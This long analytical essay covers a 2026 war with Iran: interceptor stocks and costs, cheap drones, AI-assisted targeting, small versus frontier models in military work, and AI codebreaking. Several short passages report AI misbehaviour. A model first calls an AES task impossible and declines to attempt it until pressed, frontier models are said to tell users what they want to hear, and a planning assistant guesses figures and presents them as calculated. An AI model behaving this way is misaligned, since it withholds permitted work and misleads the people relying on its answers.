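Most of the money spent on interceptors probably went on stopping ballistic missiles, which cost Iran much more than drones do. RUSI's *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank, estimates that the coalition spent at least $19 billion on missile interceptors in that time. Even if 500 of those interceptors were Patriots fired at drones, they would have cost about $2 billion, roughly a tenth of the total. The ratio of 114 therefore applies to only some of the interceptions.

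Some of the expense came from defenders firing many interceptors at a single target. The same commentary mentions cases of 10 or 11 interceptors fired at one missile and eight Patriots at one drone. Ukrainian advisers in the region were astonished at how freely coalition crews fired. Ukraine has had to ration Patriots for years, and its president said on 5 March that forces in the Middle East had used more of them in three days than Ukraine had since 2022.

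### Interceptors fired and interceptors built

Published figures for the number of Patriot missiles used differ mainly because they cover different forces and periods. Max Boot, in *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*, says the United States and its partners fired more than 1,700 in the first 16 days. CSIS estimates, as cited in Small Wars Journal (2026), that American forces alone used between 1,060 and 1,430 of their 2,330 in the 39-day campaign.

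The fighting in July used up more Patriots. Winkie and Cohen's *US weapons stockpiles continue to dwindle* reports a later CSIS estimate that fewer than 827 of about 2,200 were left. Three people who had seen Pentagon data said this was close to the government's own figure. The estimate implies that American forces had fired about 1,400. In early August, however, Stars and Stripes (2026) cited a CNN report that they had used only about half of the stock. The American total by then was therefore probably between 1,100 and 1,450. Boot's higher number is compatible with this because the Gulf states have their own Patriots.

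Estimates for THAAD, a $12.7 million interceptor for ballistic missiles, are further apart. CSIS estimated in late July that 234 to 278 of 452 remained, which would mean American forces had used 38 to 48 percent. CNN's sources said nearly 80 percent had been used.

By any of these figures, the war used interceptors much faster than factories make them. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* puts production of the latest Patriot interceptor at about 650 a year, half of which go to the United States. At that rate, American forces fired 3 to 4.5 years' worth of their deliveries in 39 days. The Army requested 3,203 more in its fiscal 2027 budget, but the first are not expected until May 2029. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, plans to raise production to 2,000 a year.

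Stocks of strike missiles also fell. American forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, and recent production has been below 200 a year. They also fired over 1,100 air-launched JASSM cruise missiles, but the Air Force has bought nearly 500 of those a year for a decade, so it can replace them in months. Steady peacetime orders can evidently keep an advanced weapon from becoming scarce.

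Early warnings that the coalition would soon run out of interceptors were too pessimistic. The March RUSI commentary predicted that American forces would exhaust their THAAD interceptors within about a month, but they still had some in the summer. By then Iran was firing far less, and the April ceasefire had paused the fighting. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* concluded that the United States had enough missiles to continue this war under any plausible scenario, and that the danger lay in a future war, above all one against China.

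The shortage has still affected decisions. According to Winkie and Cohen, NBC News reported that American commanders had begun to let some Iranian projectiles land in empty parts of a base. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, raised the shrinking stockpile at a July meeting where President Trump was considering a major escalation. Trump then announced a pause in the strikes. Caine and others had also told him of other drawbacks, so the stockpile may not have been the deciding reason.

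### Guns and interceptor drones

Gunfire was the cheapest defence against drones. RUSI reports that in the first 16 days coalition forces fired about 509,500 rounds from C-RAM guns, which are radar-guided and rapid-firing, and from similar systems. The ammunition cost around $25 million, or about $49 a round, compared with at least $19 billion for missile interceptors. RUSI's commentary includes no count of the drones the guns destroyed, so the cost per kill can't be compared. Guns also have a short range, so a country would need many of them to protect every refinery and airport.

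Even this defence could run short of materials. Replacing the ammunition would take almost 4,000 kilograms of tungsten, and China produces over 80 percent of the world's tungsten. The propellant and explosives come from the same American plants that supply the missile makers.

Interceptor drones reach further than guns and still cost very little. Ukraine developed them to deal with Russia's version of the Shahed, and its officials say that it built more than 100,000 in 2025 and that over 60 percent succeed in combat. CSIS puts the usual price at $2,000 to $4,000. At a success rate of 60 percent, a defender needs an average of 1.7 interceptor drones to destroy one Shahed:

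| Interceptor | Price per shot | Cost-exchange ratio against a $35,000 drone |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, one shot | $4 million | 114 |
| Coyote, one shot | $125,000 | 3.6 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone, 1.7 shots | $2,000 to $4,000 | 0.10 to 0.19 |

A defender using the interceptor drone spends less than a fifth of what the attacker does. The Shahed therefore had a cost advantage in the Gulf only because the defenders had not bought suitable weapons beforehand. Boot says the United States had not fielded low-cost drone defences when the war began. Once the need was obvious, the Gulf states signed agreements with Ukraine for interceptor drones and advice on using them.

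In December 2025 Ukraine's forces were receiving almost 950 interceptor drones a day, about ten times the 94 attack drones a day that Iran averaged after the opening days of the 2026 war. But Ukraine needs most of these interceptors itself, since Russia has often launched 700 drones and missiles in a day.

This is further evidence for adequate systems, in this case for defence. An interceptor drone has to recognise a known type of aircraft and steer into it, which is a narrow job for an edge model. CSIS recommends on-board AI for recognising targets and navigating when the enemy jams satellite signals. The rest of the defence is harder to buy off the shelf. Defenders have to combine radar, acoustic and camera data into one picture, assign each target to a crew, and train enough crews. Ukraine has had years of practice at this.

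More capable identification could also have kept Kuwaiti air defences from shooting down three American F-15E fighters, which they mistook for enemy aircraft in a sky full of drones and missiles. Extra accuracy is worth paying for when a defender has only seconds to tell friend from foe.

Interceptor drones can't stop ballistic missiles, which are much too fast for them. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* says there is no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD for that job. Iran fired 2,308 ballistic missiles in the first 120 days, according to Popular Information's *Iran War cost methodology, 120-day edition*. A country facing both drones and ballistic missiles needs the expensive interceptors, but it can save them for the missiles by using cheap ones against the drones.

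### The air campaign over Iran

The advanced forces worked as intended. American aircraft and missiles struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Israel struck over 750 more. American officials said the two countries had hit over 15,000 targets by the fourteenth day. AI-assisted targeting may have helped them sustain that pace, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the aircraft, bombs and spies.

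The bombing also reduced the number of weapons that the defenders had to shoot down. Destroying a launcher is more efficient than shooting down each missile it fires. Israel's military said that it had disabled 70 percent of Iran's ballistic missile launchers by day 16, and Iranian missile and drone attacks fell by 80 to 90 percent from their peak. The loss of many Iranian commanders probably contributed to the fall, and Iran may also have been saving its remaining weapons.

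Bombing was less effective against the drones. Boot points out that Shaheds are small, easy to hide and quick to launch, so Iran could keep firing them throughout the campaign.

Control of the air made the attack much cheaper. In the first days, American forces relied on long-range missiles to avoid flying over Iranian air defences. After suppressing those defences, they could fly close enough to drop ordinary bombs fitted with JDAM guidance kits. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* prices a Tomahawk at $2.6 million and a guided bomb at about $100,000. Each delivers a 1,000-pound payload very precisely, but a Tomahawk costs about 26 times as much. The comparison excludes the cost of the aircraft and crews needed to drop the bombs.

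The attackers therefore also used many cheap precision weapons, and their campaign depended on expensive aircraft. American forces also fired some LUCAS drones, which are copies of the Shahed, but CSIS says that LUCAS was not yet in serial production. The war did not test what the United States could do with large numbers of cheap drones.

The war was also not much of a test of advanced aircraft against strong defences. Bruegel describes Iran's air force as rudimentary and its modern air defences as limited, and contrasts them with Russia's large air force and highly sophisticated missile network. An air force that had to keep its distance from such a network would use the expensive missiles for longer and run down its stockpiles faster.

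### The loss of 45 Reapers

The main exception to the coalition's success in the air was the MQ-9 Reaper, a large, reusable American drone that carries sensors and missiles. American officials said in August that the military had lost at least 45 of them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged by early October, so Reapers made up more than half.

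Iranian fire appears to have brought down very few of the listed crewed aircraft in flight, among them an F-15E, an A-10 attack aircraft and an Apache helicopter. Iran also damaged five tanker aircraft and an E-3 radar plane on the ground in Saudi Arabia, and American forces destroyed six of their own aircraft during rescue operations.

The Reaper is the kind of drone that Calcara and colleagues considered vulnerable to air defences. Iran's defences could not stop the bombing, but they could evidently still threaten such aircraft. The loss figure covers all Reapers lost in operations against Iran, so it may include crashes and drones destroyed on the ground.

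A high loss rate can also reflect a choice to accept more risk. CSIS notes that the United States is much more willing to risk uncrewed aircraft than crewed ones, and all 45 aircraft lost were uncrewed. Cheaper drones would have made the same losses easier to bear, provided that their sensors were good enough for the missions.

### Damage to bases and shipping

Iran's attacks did expensive damage even though the coalition stopped most of them. The Washington Post examined satellite images and found 228 damaged structures at American bases. CSIS estimates that repairs will cost between $4 billion and $9.4 billion, a substantial part of the roughly $40 billion it estimated the war had cost the Pentagon by early summer. The images show no stray craters, and most of the buildings Iran hit were left unusable.

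RUSI counts at least a dozen damaged radars and satellite terminals. The harm goes beyond the equipment itself, because a defender with fewer radars tends to waste more interceptors. One drone attack killed six American service members.

Most of these estimates combine drones and missiles, so the drones' share of the damage is unknown. A drone can hit a fixed building without AI if it has accurate navigation and the building's coordinates, and CSIS notes that Iran had decades to prepare its target lists. Drones with better AI would have been more useful against mobile launchers or aircraft that had just moved. CSIS suggests that Iran may have needed Russian or Chinese intelligence to find such targets.

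Assessments differ on whether the attacks hindered American operations. CSIS found little evidence that they did so significantly during the first campaign. Bruegel wrote in March that American forces had pulled back from some of their 13 bases in the region and that their aircraft were taking off from further away. Both can be right, because an air force can keep bombing from distant bases if it uses more fuel and flies for longer. In October, after the main campaign, CBS News' *Iran War Updates* reported that the United States had quietly reduced its presence at posts in the Middle East because of attacks and threats from Iran and its Houthi allies in Yemen.

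Iran's drones could not shoot down bombers or save the country's leaders, and most of its missile launchers were out of action within weeks. But the drones and missiles could make the war long and costly for richer opponents. Boot points out that the bombing neither toppled the government nor secured Iran's stock of nearly 1,000 pounds of enriched uranium.

Iran has had its most lasting success at sea, where it does not need to get through the defences of a well-protected base. It has attacked merchant ships with missiles, mines and drones. On 3 December American forces destroyed a sea drone that was trying to lay mines in the Strait of Hormuz, the second in a week. The US military says it has guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months, so Iran has not closed the strait completely. But the escorts are expensive, and in late October, almost eight months into the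 war, oil cost $112 a barrel.

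## Which military tasks need the strongest models

A $70 module can steer a drone into a vehicle that its pilot has already marked. Testing whether a cheap model is also good enough for a headquarters or a cyber unit means giving it and a frontier model the same work. Researchers have made this comparison on questions about military doctrine and on several kinds of cyber task. The evidence on targeting and planning comes from the Iran war and a few exercises, where no one compared a strong model with a weak one.

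### Answering questions from the manuals

Many of a soldier's questions have an answer in an official manual. EdgeRunner AI built an edge model, EdgeRunner 20B, for these questions by further training gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) compared the model with GPT-5, then one of the best models in the world.

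They used four sets of questions. Language models helped to produce the sets on combat arms (mainly infantry work), combat medicine and general military knowledge, and three US Army officers checked them. A former Army cyber expert wrote the fourth set without AI. Both models answered at three levels of reasoning effort, meaning how much work they do before replying. A third model, Atla Selene 1, marked the answers. The table gives the winner of each of the 12 comparisons:

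| Test set | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | 180 | Tie | Tie | EdgeRunner 20B |
| Combat medicine | 446 | Tie | Tie | GPT-5 |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | GPT-5 | EdgeRunner 20B | EdgeRunner 20B |

EdgeRunner 20B won three comparisons, lost two and tied seven. A tie means the difference could easily be due to chance, and doesn't show that the models are equally good. On the cyber questions at medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5, but this counts as a tie because there were only 142 questions. With 5,000 questions, a difference of about 5 percent in the number of errors was enough to decide the winner.

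The way the company made the tests may have helped its model, EdgeRunner 20B. The software that generated the training data also generated, with different instructions, the questions in both sets where the model won. FitzGerald and colleagues removed close duplicates, but the model had still been trained on a great deal of similar material. It did not win on the cyber questions, which the expert wrote from scratch. However, it lost on the medical questions, even though the same software generated them.

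EdgeRunner AI also has a product to sell. It keeps the questions secret for national security reasons, although American service members and civil servants can ask to audit them. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5.

Even with these limits, the test is reasonable evidence that a small model can do this kind of work. If the answer is in a manual, the model mainly needs the manual's contents, which extra training can supply. A larger model could probably do as well if its users let it search the same manuals, so the small model's more lasting advantages are its cost and its ability to work offline.

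A model that runs on a good laptop has no charge per question. FitzGerald and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 would cost about $250 a year for someone who asks it 25 questions each working day, about $6,300 for someone who gives it 25 long research tasks a day, and about $14,500 for a monitoring job that runs every minute.

In Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*, the investor Sherman Williams argues that a model 85 percent as capable that works at the front "beats GPT-5 in a data center you can't reach". If usefulness were capability multiplied by availability, the distant model would be the better choice wherever the link to it worked more than 85 percent of the time. Jamming will often push a platoon's link below that figure, while a headquarters with buried cables will usually stay above it. Data centres are also targets, however, and Iran has attacked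 one that Amazon runs in Bahrain.

At high effort, EdgeRunner 20B made 69 percent more errors than GPT-5 on the medical test. That should worry anyone who wants to rely on a small model at the front, because a medic treating a casualty in a trench is among the users most likely to have no connection and among those for whom a wrong answer matters most.

### Finding and choosing targets

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, has said that analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and only 3 percent analysing it. Maven's first tools were computer-vision models that marked vehicles and people for an analyst to check. Palantir's Maven Smart System later put these detections on a single map with other intelligence and a list of available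 weapons. Staffs can now find a target, choose a weapon and order the strike in one system instead of the eight or nine they used to need.

Much of the saving in staff came before frontier models arrived. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Palantir did not announce that it was bringing Claude to classified networks until November 2024.

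Claude then seems to have increased targeting capacity again. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's vision models. The official said computer vision raised the number of targets staffs could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

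American forces never needed to strike 5,000 targets a day in Iran. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped them strike 13,000 in 38 days. That is an average of 342 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

Computer vision alone would therefore have been fast enough if staffs processed no more than about three targets for each one they struck. The supply of aircraft, bombs and worthwhile targets probably limited strikes more than the software did. The extra capacity may still have let commanders choose from a longer list of targets in Iran. It could matter more in a war with China, which has many more targets, including mobile launchers that a staff has to find and attack within minutes.

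Even the role of the older software is uncertain. The official's figures come from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who points out in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the first day's 1,000 strikes were not necessarily due to AI. Planners draw up lists of possible targets long before a war begins.

People who have studied Maven disagree about how much Claude contributed. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls Claude an add-on, because the parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage predate large language models. On this account, Claude coordinated the other tools and made them easier to use but did not recommend targets.

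Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other companies' models months earlier. He also said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either, according to Vincent. Michael's department is fighting Anthropic in court, so he is hardly neutral. If he is right, one frontier model can replace another in this job, but his account doesn't show whether a small model could, because the replacements were also frontier models.

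Faster targeting can also leave less time for checking. Early in the war, an American Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab. The building had once belonged to the military base next door, but a fence was put up between them some time between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One concludes that the staff was selecting targets faster than it could verify them. GZERO Media (2026) reports a similar warning from Manson that commanders still make the final decision but are losing the ability to cross-check what they see.

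Processing 5,000 entries a day from an outdated list only produces mistakes sooner. A more capable model could still be valuable if staffs used it to check targets, for instance by comparing every entry with recent satellite images and flagging buildings whose surroundings had changed. Failing to notice one school on the list can outweigh many hours saved, so extra accuracy matters more in this job than extra speed.

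Steckler finds that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the air strikes on Iran but brought no strategic success. He compares the number of targets struck to the number of bombs dropped on Vietnam, a notoriously poor measure of progress. Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of The Economist, sees "operational excellence" but no "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the aims of the war.

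This is a criticism of the war plan more than of the software. The strikes put most of Iran's missile launchers out of action within weeks. But bombing was unlikely to achieve some goals, such as securing Iran's enriched uranium, and choosing targets faster could not change that.

Stanley thinks the Pentagon's main weakness is now its disconnected supply data. He said the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting this data, from the first supplier to the front, to prepare for a war of 90 or 180 days. A stronger model can do little to help while those records sit in separate systems.

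### Planning operations

Supporters of frontier models expect them to be very useful in planning, but the best-documented trials used models that are now old. In late May 2025, the US Army War College tested Donovan, Scale AI's planning assistant, in a week-long classified war game. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report that Donovan calculated unreliably, lacked real geospatial reasoning, and had no reliable memory beyond the text it could process at once.

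*Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) explains why the first two matter for a movement table, the schedule that tells units when to leave and when they will arrive. When a planner asked Donovan for a travel time, it guessed a plausible answer instead of calculating one.

Suppose 100 lorries, spaced 100 metres apart, have to drive 60 kilometres at 20 kilometres an hour. The first arrives after three hours. The column is about 10 kilometres long, so the last arrives half an hour later. If the assistant leaves out that half hour, it may send a second column through a crossroads that the first is still blocking.

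A stronger language model would make fewer mistakes like this, but better tools would also reduce them. An ordinary program can do the calculation correctly every time, and mapping software can measure the road. A modest model with these tools could well produce better movement tables than a frontier model without them. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* recommends a similar hybrid of generative AI and software that follows explicit rules. The War College got no such improvement, because the programme that paid for its Donovan licences could not pay for further development.

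Two exercises in July 2025 showed how an assistant can affect the people who use it. In a game about the Pacific, one team asked the assistant Donovan, which was running OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked sound but required resources the team did not have. The players noticed this after half an hour, yet one of them deferred to Donovan, saying "The machine said it was okay". Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

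A better model would presumably produce fewer bad plans, but its users might check it less, because people tend to trust a tool that has usually been right. The remaining mistakes could then do more harm than Donovan's, which the players found fairly quickly.

In the other exercise, Army strategists in training had to recommend an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. None of them mentioned Taiwan, and it did not appear in Donovan's output either. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that generative AI cannot do the reasoning people use in unprecedented situations.

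That conclusion is much too broad for the evidence. The students also missed Taiwan, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Since then, AI models have found original results in mathematics and cryptography that human experts had missed. This shows that the models can go beyond familiar patterns, though it doesn't guarantee good strategy, because a proof is easier to check than a war plan.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and another trial went better. Small Wars Journal describes a November 2025 war game at the Army's Command and General Staff College in which AI helped novice planners get more done and apply doctrine in greater depth. EdgeRunner AI put knowledge of doctrine into a small model, so novices might gain much of this benefit without a frontier model.

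Some companies argue that planning needs specialised models more than larger ones. Andrew Markoff, a former Marine who co-founded Smack Technologies, told Defense One that models like Claude cannot work out which munitions have to be where, and when, in a complex operation. His company has raised $32 million to build models trained on military problems, which gives him a financial interest in the claim.

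Nobody has published a trial in which a strong model and a weak one planned against each other under realistic conditions. For now, the case for having the strongest planner rests on the argument that it would detect traps several moves before its opponent did.

### Breaking codes and finding software flaws

The strongest evidence that some military tasks need frontier models comes from cyber operations. One example concerns HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a mathematical method of confirming who sent a message). HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for resisting attacks by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

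Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in about 60 hours, for about $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, and one dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work. The researcher who supervised them was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

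The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited before, and effectively halves the strength of a key. For the smallest version of HAWK, it reduces the work of recovering a key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break. HAWK was not yet in use, so the discovery put no real system at risk.

The cost, excluding training the model, was less than that of a single Coyote interceptor. A comparable flaw in a system an enemy uses could let an intelligence service forge orders or read a whole army's communications, an advantage that few weapons bought for $100,000 could match.

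A force could instead run a cheaper model many more times. If each attempt costs a hundredth as much, the cheaper model should produce more successes for the same money as long as its chance of success is more than a hundredth of the stronger model's. This works only if the force can tell which attempts succeeded. Anthropic could confirm that the HAWK attack worked by running it from start to finish, but it could not do that with its other main result, an improved attack on a weakened version of the common AES cipher. Mythos found that attack in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month verifying it. A thousand attempts by a weaker model could leave a unit with many claims it had no time to check.

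Researchers from Anthropic and three universities have built *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a collection of cryptographic schemes for testing how well AI models can break them. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* gives results for five models, including Mythos 5, GPT-5.5 and an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.2:

| Part of the benchmark | Weakest result | Strongest result |
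|---|---|---|
| First-tier schemes broken | 65% | 86% |
| Second-tier schemes broken at full strength | 6 | 12 |
| Scaled-down schemes broken | 24 | 61 |

Even the weakest of the five models broke most of the first-tier schemes, but on the other two parts the strongest result was at least twice the weakest. Greater capability therefore helped much more on some codebreaking tasks than on others.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar pattern when it compared cheaper open-weight models with leading closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. On tasks that both could solve every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost 28 cents on tasks where Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45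 times as much. It makes no sense to pay that much more for work that a cheap model can already do reliably.

The cheaper models did less well on the institute's simulated 32-step attack. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, while DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than an older closed model that was not at the frontier. A low price does not help an attacker whose model stops a third of the way through. AISI also warns that these results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so a well-guarded network would probably be harder for every model.

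Security researchers disagree about whether finding software flaws needs a model like Mythos. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports that small, cheap models recovered much of Mythos's analysis of flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate the model. Fort, whose company AISLE sells security tools, argues that the system around a model, with expert knowledge built into it, matters more than the model.

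The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that the small models had a much easier job because AISLE gave them the relevant code. It cites an experiment in which Semgrep, another security company, gave other models the files containing two of the flaws but no further hints. Even frontier models such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 failed to find them. AISLE accepts that turning a flaw into a working attack may require a model as capable as Mythos.

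AISLE answered with a second test. Its *System Over Model* reports that a simple program using small models could scan a whole codebase without being told where to look. The program repeatedly detected one of the flaws, in the FreeBSD operating system, and found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* replies that the FreeBSD flaw was the simpler of the two, and that AISLE had not shown the same for the harder one, in OpenBSD.

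Knowing where to look matters because most code is harmless. Suppose a program has 10,000 files and one contains a serious flaw. A model that wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless files produces about 500 false alarms, and a model that wrongly flags 0.1 percent produces about ten. An expert who can check 20 alarms a day would need five weeks for the first list and half a day for the second. A well-designed system can filter out many false alarms automatically, which supports Fort's argument, but a better model produces fewer to begin with.

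RAND argues in a 2026 study of four competitions in future warfare that AI may favour the defender in cyberspace. HAWK illustrates how that could happen, since Anthropic found the weakness before anyone relied on the scheme. Defenders can examine their own source code, which attackers often cannot see, and one patch can protect every copy of a program. However, many organisations are slow to install patches, and armed forces keep some equipment for decades.

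The defender's advantage also depends on having a model about as good as the attacker's, because the defender won't be able to fix flaws that only the attacker's model can find. A defender who uses last year's model may be exposed to attackers who use this year's.

### Consistency and guessing

The most capable model can still be unreliable. Suppose a model reads a certain road sign correctly nine times out of ten. It has a 90 percent chance of passing a test that shows it the sign once, but only a 35 percent chance of reading the sign correctly ten times in a row (0.9 to the 10th power). Military work often requires this kind of repeated success, which most tests don't measure.

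Even Claude Mythos Preview needed repeated prompting to do its best work. Anthropic reports that when a researcher asked it to improve on the known attacks on AES, it first answered that this was impossible and did not try. It found its new attack only after the researcher had told it several times to look for something original. A user who accepted the first answer would have concluded that the model could not do the task.

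Machines that have to see and move are hard to make dependable too. Steckler points out that Waymo's driverless cars carry bulky sensors and large batteries and drive only on roads the company has checked, yet still need help from remote operators in difficult situations. A small drone cannot carry such equipment, and the best object-detection models for edge devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than the laboratory versions.

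A model may guess when it can't work out an answer. Pete Walker, of the defence AI firm IntelliGenesis, told Defense One that the big frontier models often give users the answers they want to hear. His company is working on an alternative that challenges users' assumptions, so he has a commercial interest in the criticism. But Donovan did guess at travel times it could not calculate.

The number of wrong answers a staff receives from a model depends on how many questions the model answers correctly and how often it guesses on the rest. If one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60 percent of the rest, it gives 12 wrong answers. If another answers only 50 correctly but guesses wrongly on 10 percent of the rest, it gives five wrong answers and responds "I don't know" 45 times.

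The first model is more useful to an analyst who has time to check every answer, because it gives 30 more correct ones. The second may be safer for an officer who has two minutes to decide whether a building is still a barracks, because it usually flags questions it can't answer, and the officer can then ask for another photograph or hold fire.

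## What it takes to buy, test and maintain these systems

Small Ukrainian firms build drones with on-board AI by the thousand. The United States, with a defence budget of roughly $1 trillion for 2026, has struggled to buy even drones without AI in those numbers. American engineers have known for decades how to make a weapon recognise and follow a target, so the difficulty is mostly in how a large military specifies, pays for and checks what it buys.

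### Why rich militaries struggle to buy simple weapons

Many offices have a say in what a new weapon must do. One wants an encrypted radio and another wants a battery that works in the Arctic. Each request may be sensible, but if five of them each raise the price by 15 percent, the price doubles. Under the square law, a drone that costs twice as much has to be four times as effective to be worth buying. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, says the habit of adding requirements grew out of past failures, because each cost overrun led to new rules and officials learned to put compliance first.

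Small orders also raise the price. Suppose a firm spends $20 million on designing a drone, testing it and equipping a factory, and $1,000 on making each one. If the military orders 2,000, the firm has to charge $11,000 for each to break even. If the military orders 200,000, the firm can charge $1,100.

Certification adds to the fixed cost. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that testing takes 15 percent of development spending on guided weapons and 21 percent on fixed-wing aircraft. The Pentagon also keeps lists, known as Blue UAS, of approved commercial drones that military units can buy more easily. Terrill (2026) reports in *How startups are reshaping the Pentagon’s drone industry* that about half of the 19 finalists in one 2026 competition already had a product on those lists.

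American law keeps Chinese components out of military drones, for the good reason that China could cut off supplies in a war or tamper with the parts. But China makes most of the world's cheap motors, batteries and flight controllers. The Pentagon is now paying several thousand dollars for a type of drone that costs several hundred in Ukraine. One manufacturer said that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", which can't be true of whole drones at those prices. Wages explain part of the gap. Steckler was told that one Ukrainian manufacturer pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of the American figure.

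Congress ties money to existing programmes, which have defenders. The Air Force tried for over a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on one better able to withstand jamming, but legislators who disliked the replacement plans kept blocking the retirement. New programmes face closer questioning. When Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, asked a House committee for funding, its members demanded a line-by-line account, and he left feeling "punched in the face for 30 minutes". The committee had some cause for suspicion, as the Pentagon has now failed nine audits, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

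### Four American drone programmes

| Programme | Aim | Delivered | Cost of each | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Thousands of attritable systems | Hundreds by August 2025 | About $100,000 for its most common drone | Missed its two-year deadline |
| Drone Dominance | More than 200,000 small drones by 2027 | 13,440 by 25 August 2026 | Roughly $2,900 to $5,500 | 60 percent of the first order after five months |
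| LUCAS | A cheap long-range attack drone | Some of the 1,300 one-way drones sent to the Middle East in 2026 | About $35,000 | About 18 months for the whole acquisition process; first deployed within about six months of the contract |
| Massed Modular Aircraft | 500 successors to the Reaper by 2032 | None | About $10 million (planned) | Flight tests due in late 2028 |

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator drone program in August 2023, mainly with China in mind. In January 2025 senior officials still said it was on schedule, according to *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025). Seven months later it had delivered only hundreds of drones, most of them Switchblades, a model that had struggled in Ukraine.

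Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key reason. Hicks had tried to save time by using money the armed services already had instead of seeking a new budget line. The services then insisted on using their existing contracts, and a committee of their officers chose the drones. Separate offices managed the Switchblade aircraft and its munition.

Drone Dominance instead holds competitions called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the drones and the Pentagon orders from the best firms. The first 11 winners were supposed to deliver 22,320 drones within four and a half months. After more than five, they had delivered 13,440, and only three firms had finished, according to Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. Some of the delivered drones were still waiting for inspection. In 2024, Ukraine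 could already make 13,440 drones in little more than a day. Roblin blames the late deliveries on a shortage of parts made outside China.

The programme is improving quickly, though. In the first Gauntlet, only 24 percent of the drones reached 10 kilometres. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that in the second, later the same year, all 11 models that operators tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 more drones from the new winners. Harper puts the first order at about 30,000 rather than 22,320, so the exact total is uncertain.

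The price range in the table comes from dividing the budget by the number of drones. The Army spoke of buying about 340,000 drones for $1 billion, or $2,900 each. If $1.1 billion buys only 200,000, each costs $5,500.

LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, moved quickly from contract to deployment. Its maker, SpektreWorks, may have as few as 15 employees. The company won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and on 3 December US Central Command announced that the first squadron had deployed to the Middle East, according to Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). Central Command has put the price at about $35,000. Copying a weapon that already worked must have helped, because it left less to debate. The programme has not yet shown that it can produce in quantity. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone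 Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) gives a total of 1,300 one-way attack drones, but that figure covers every kind, not just LUCAS.

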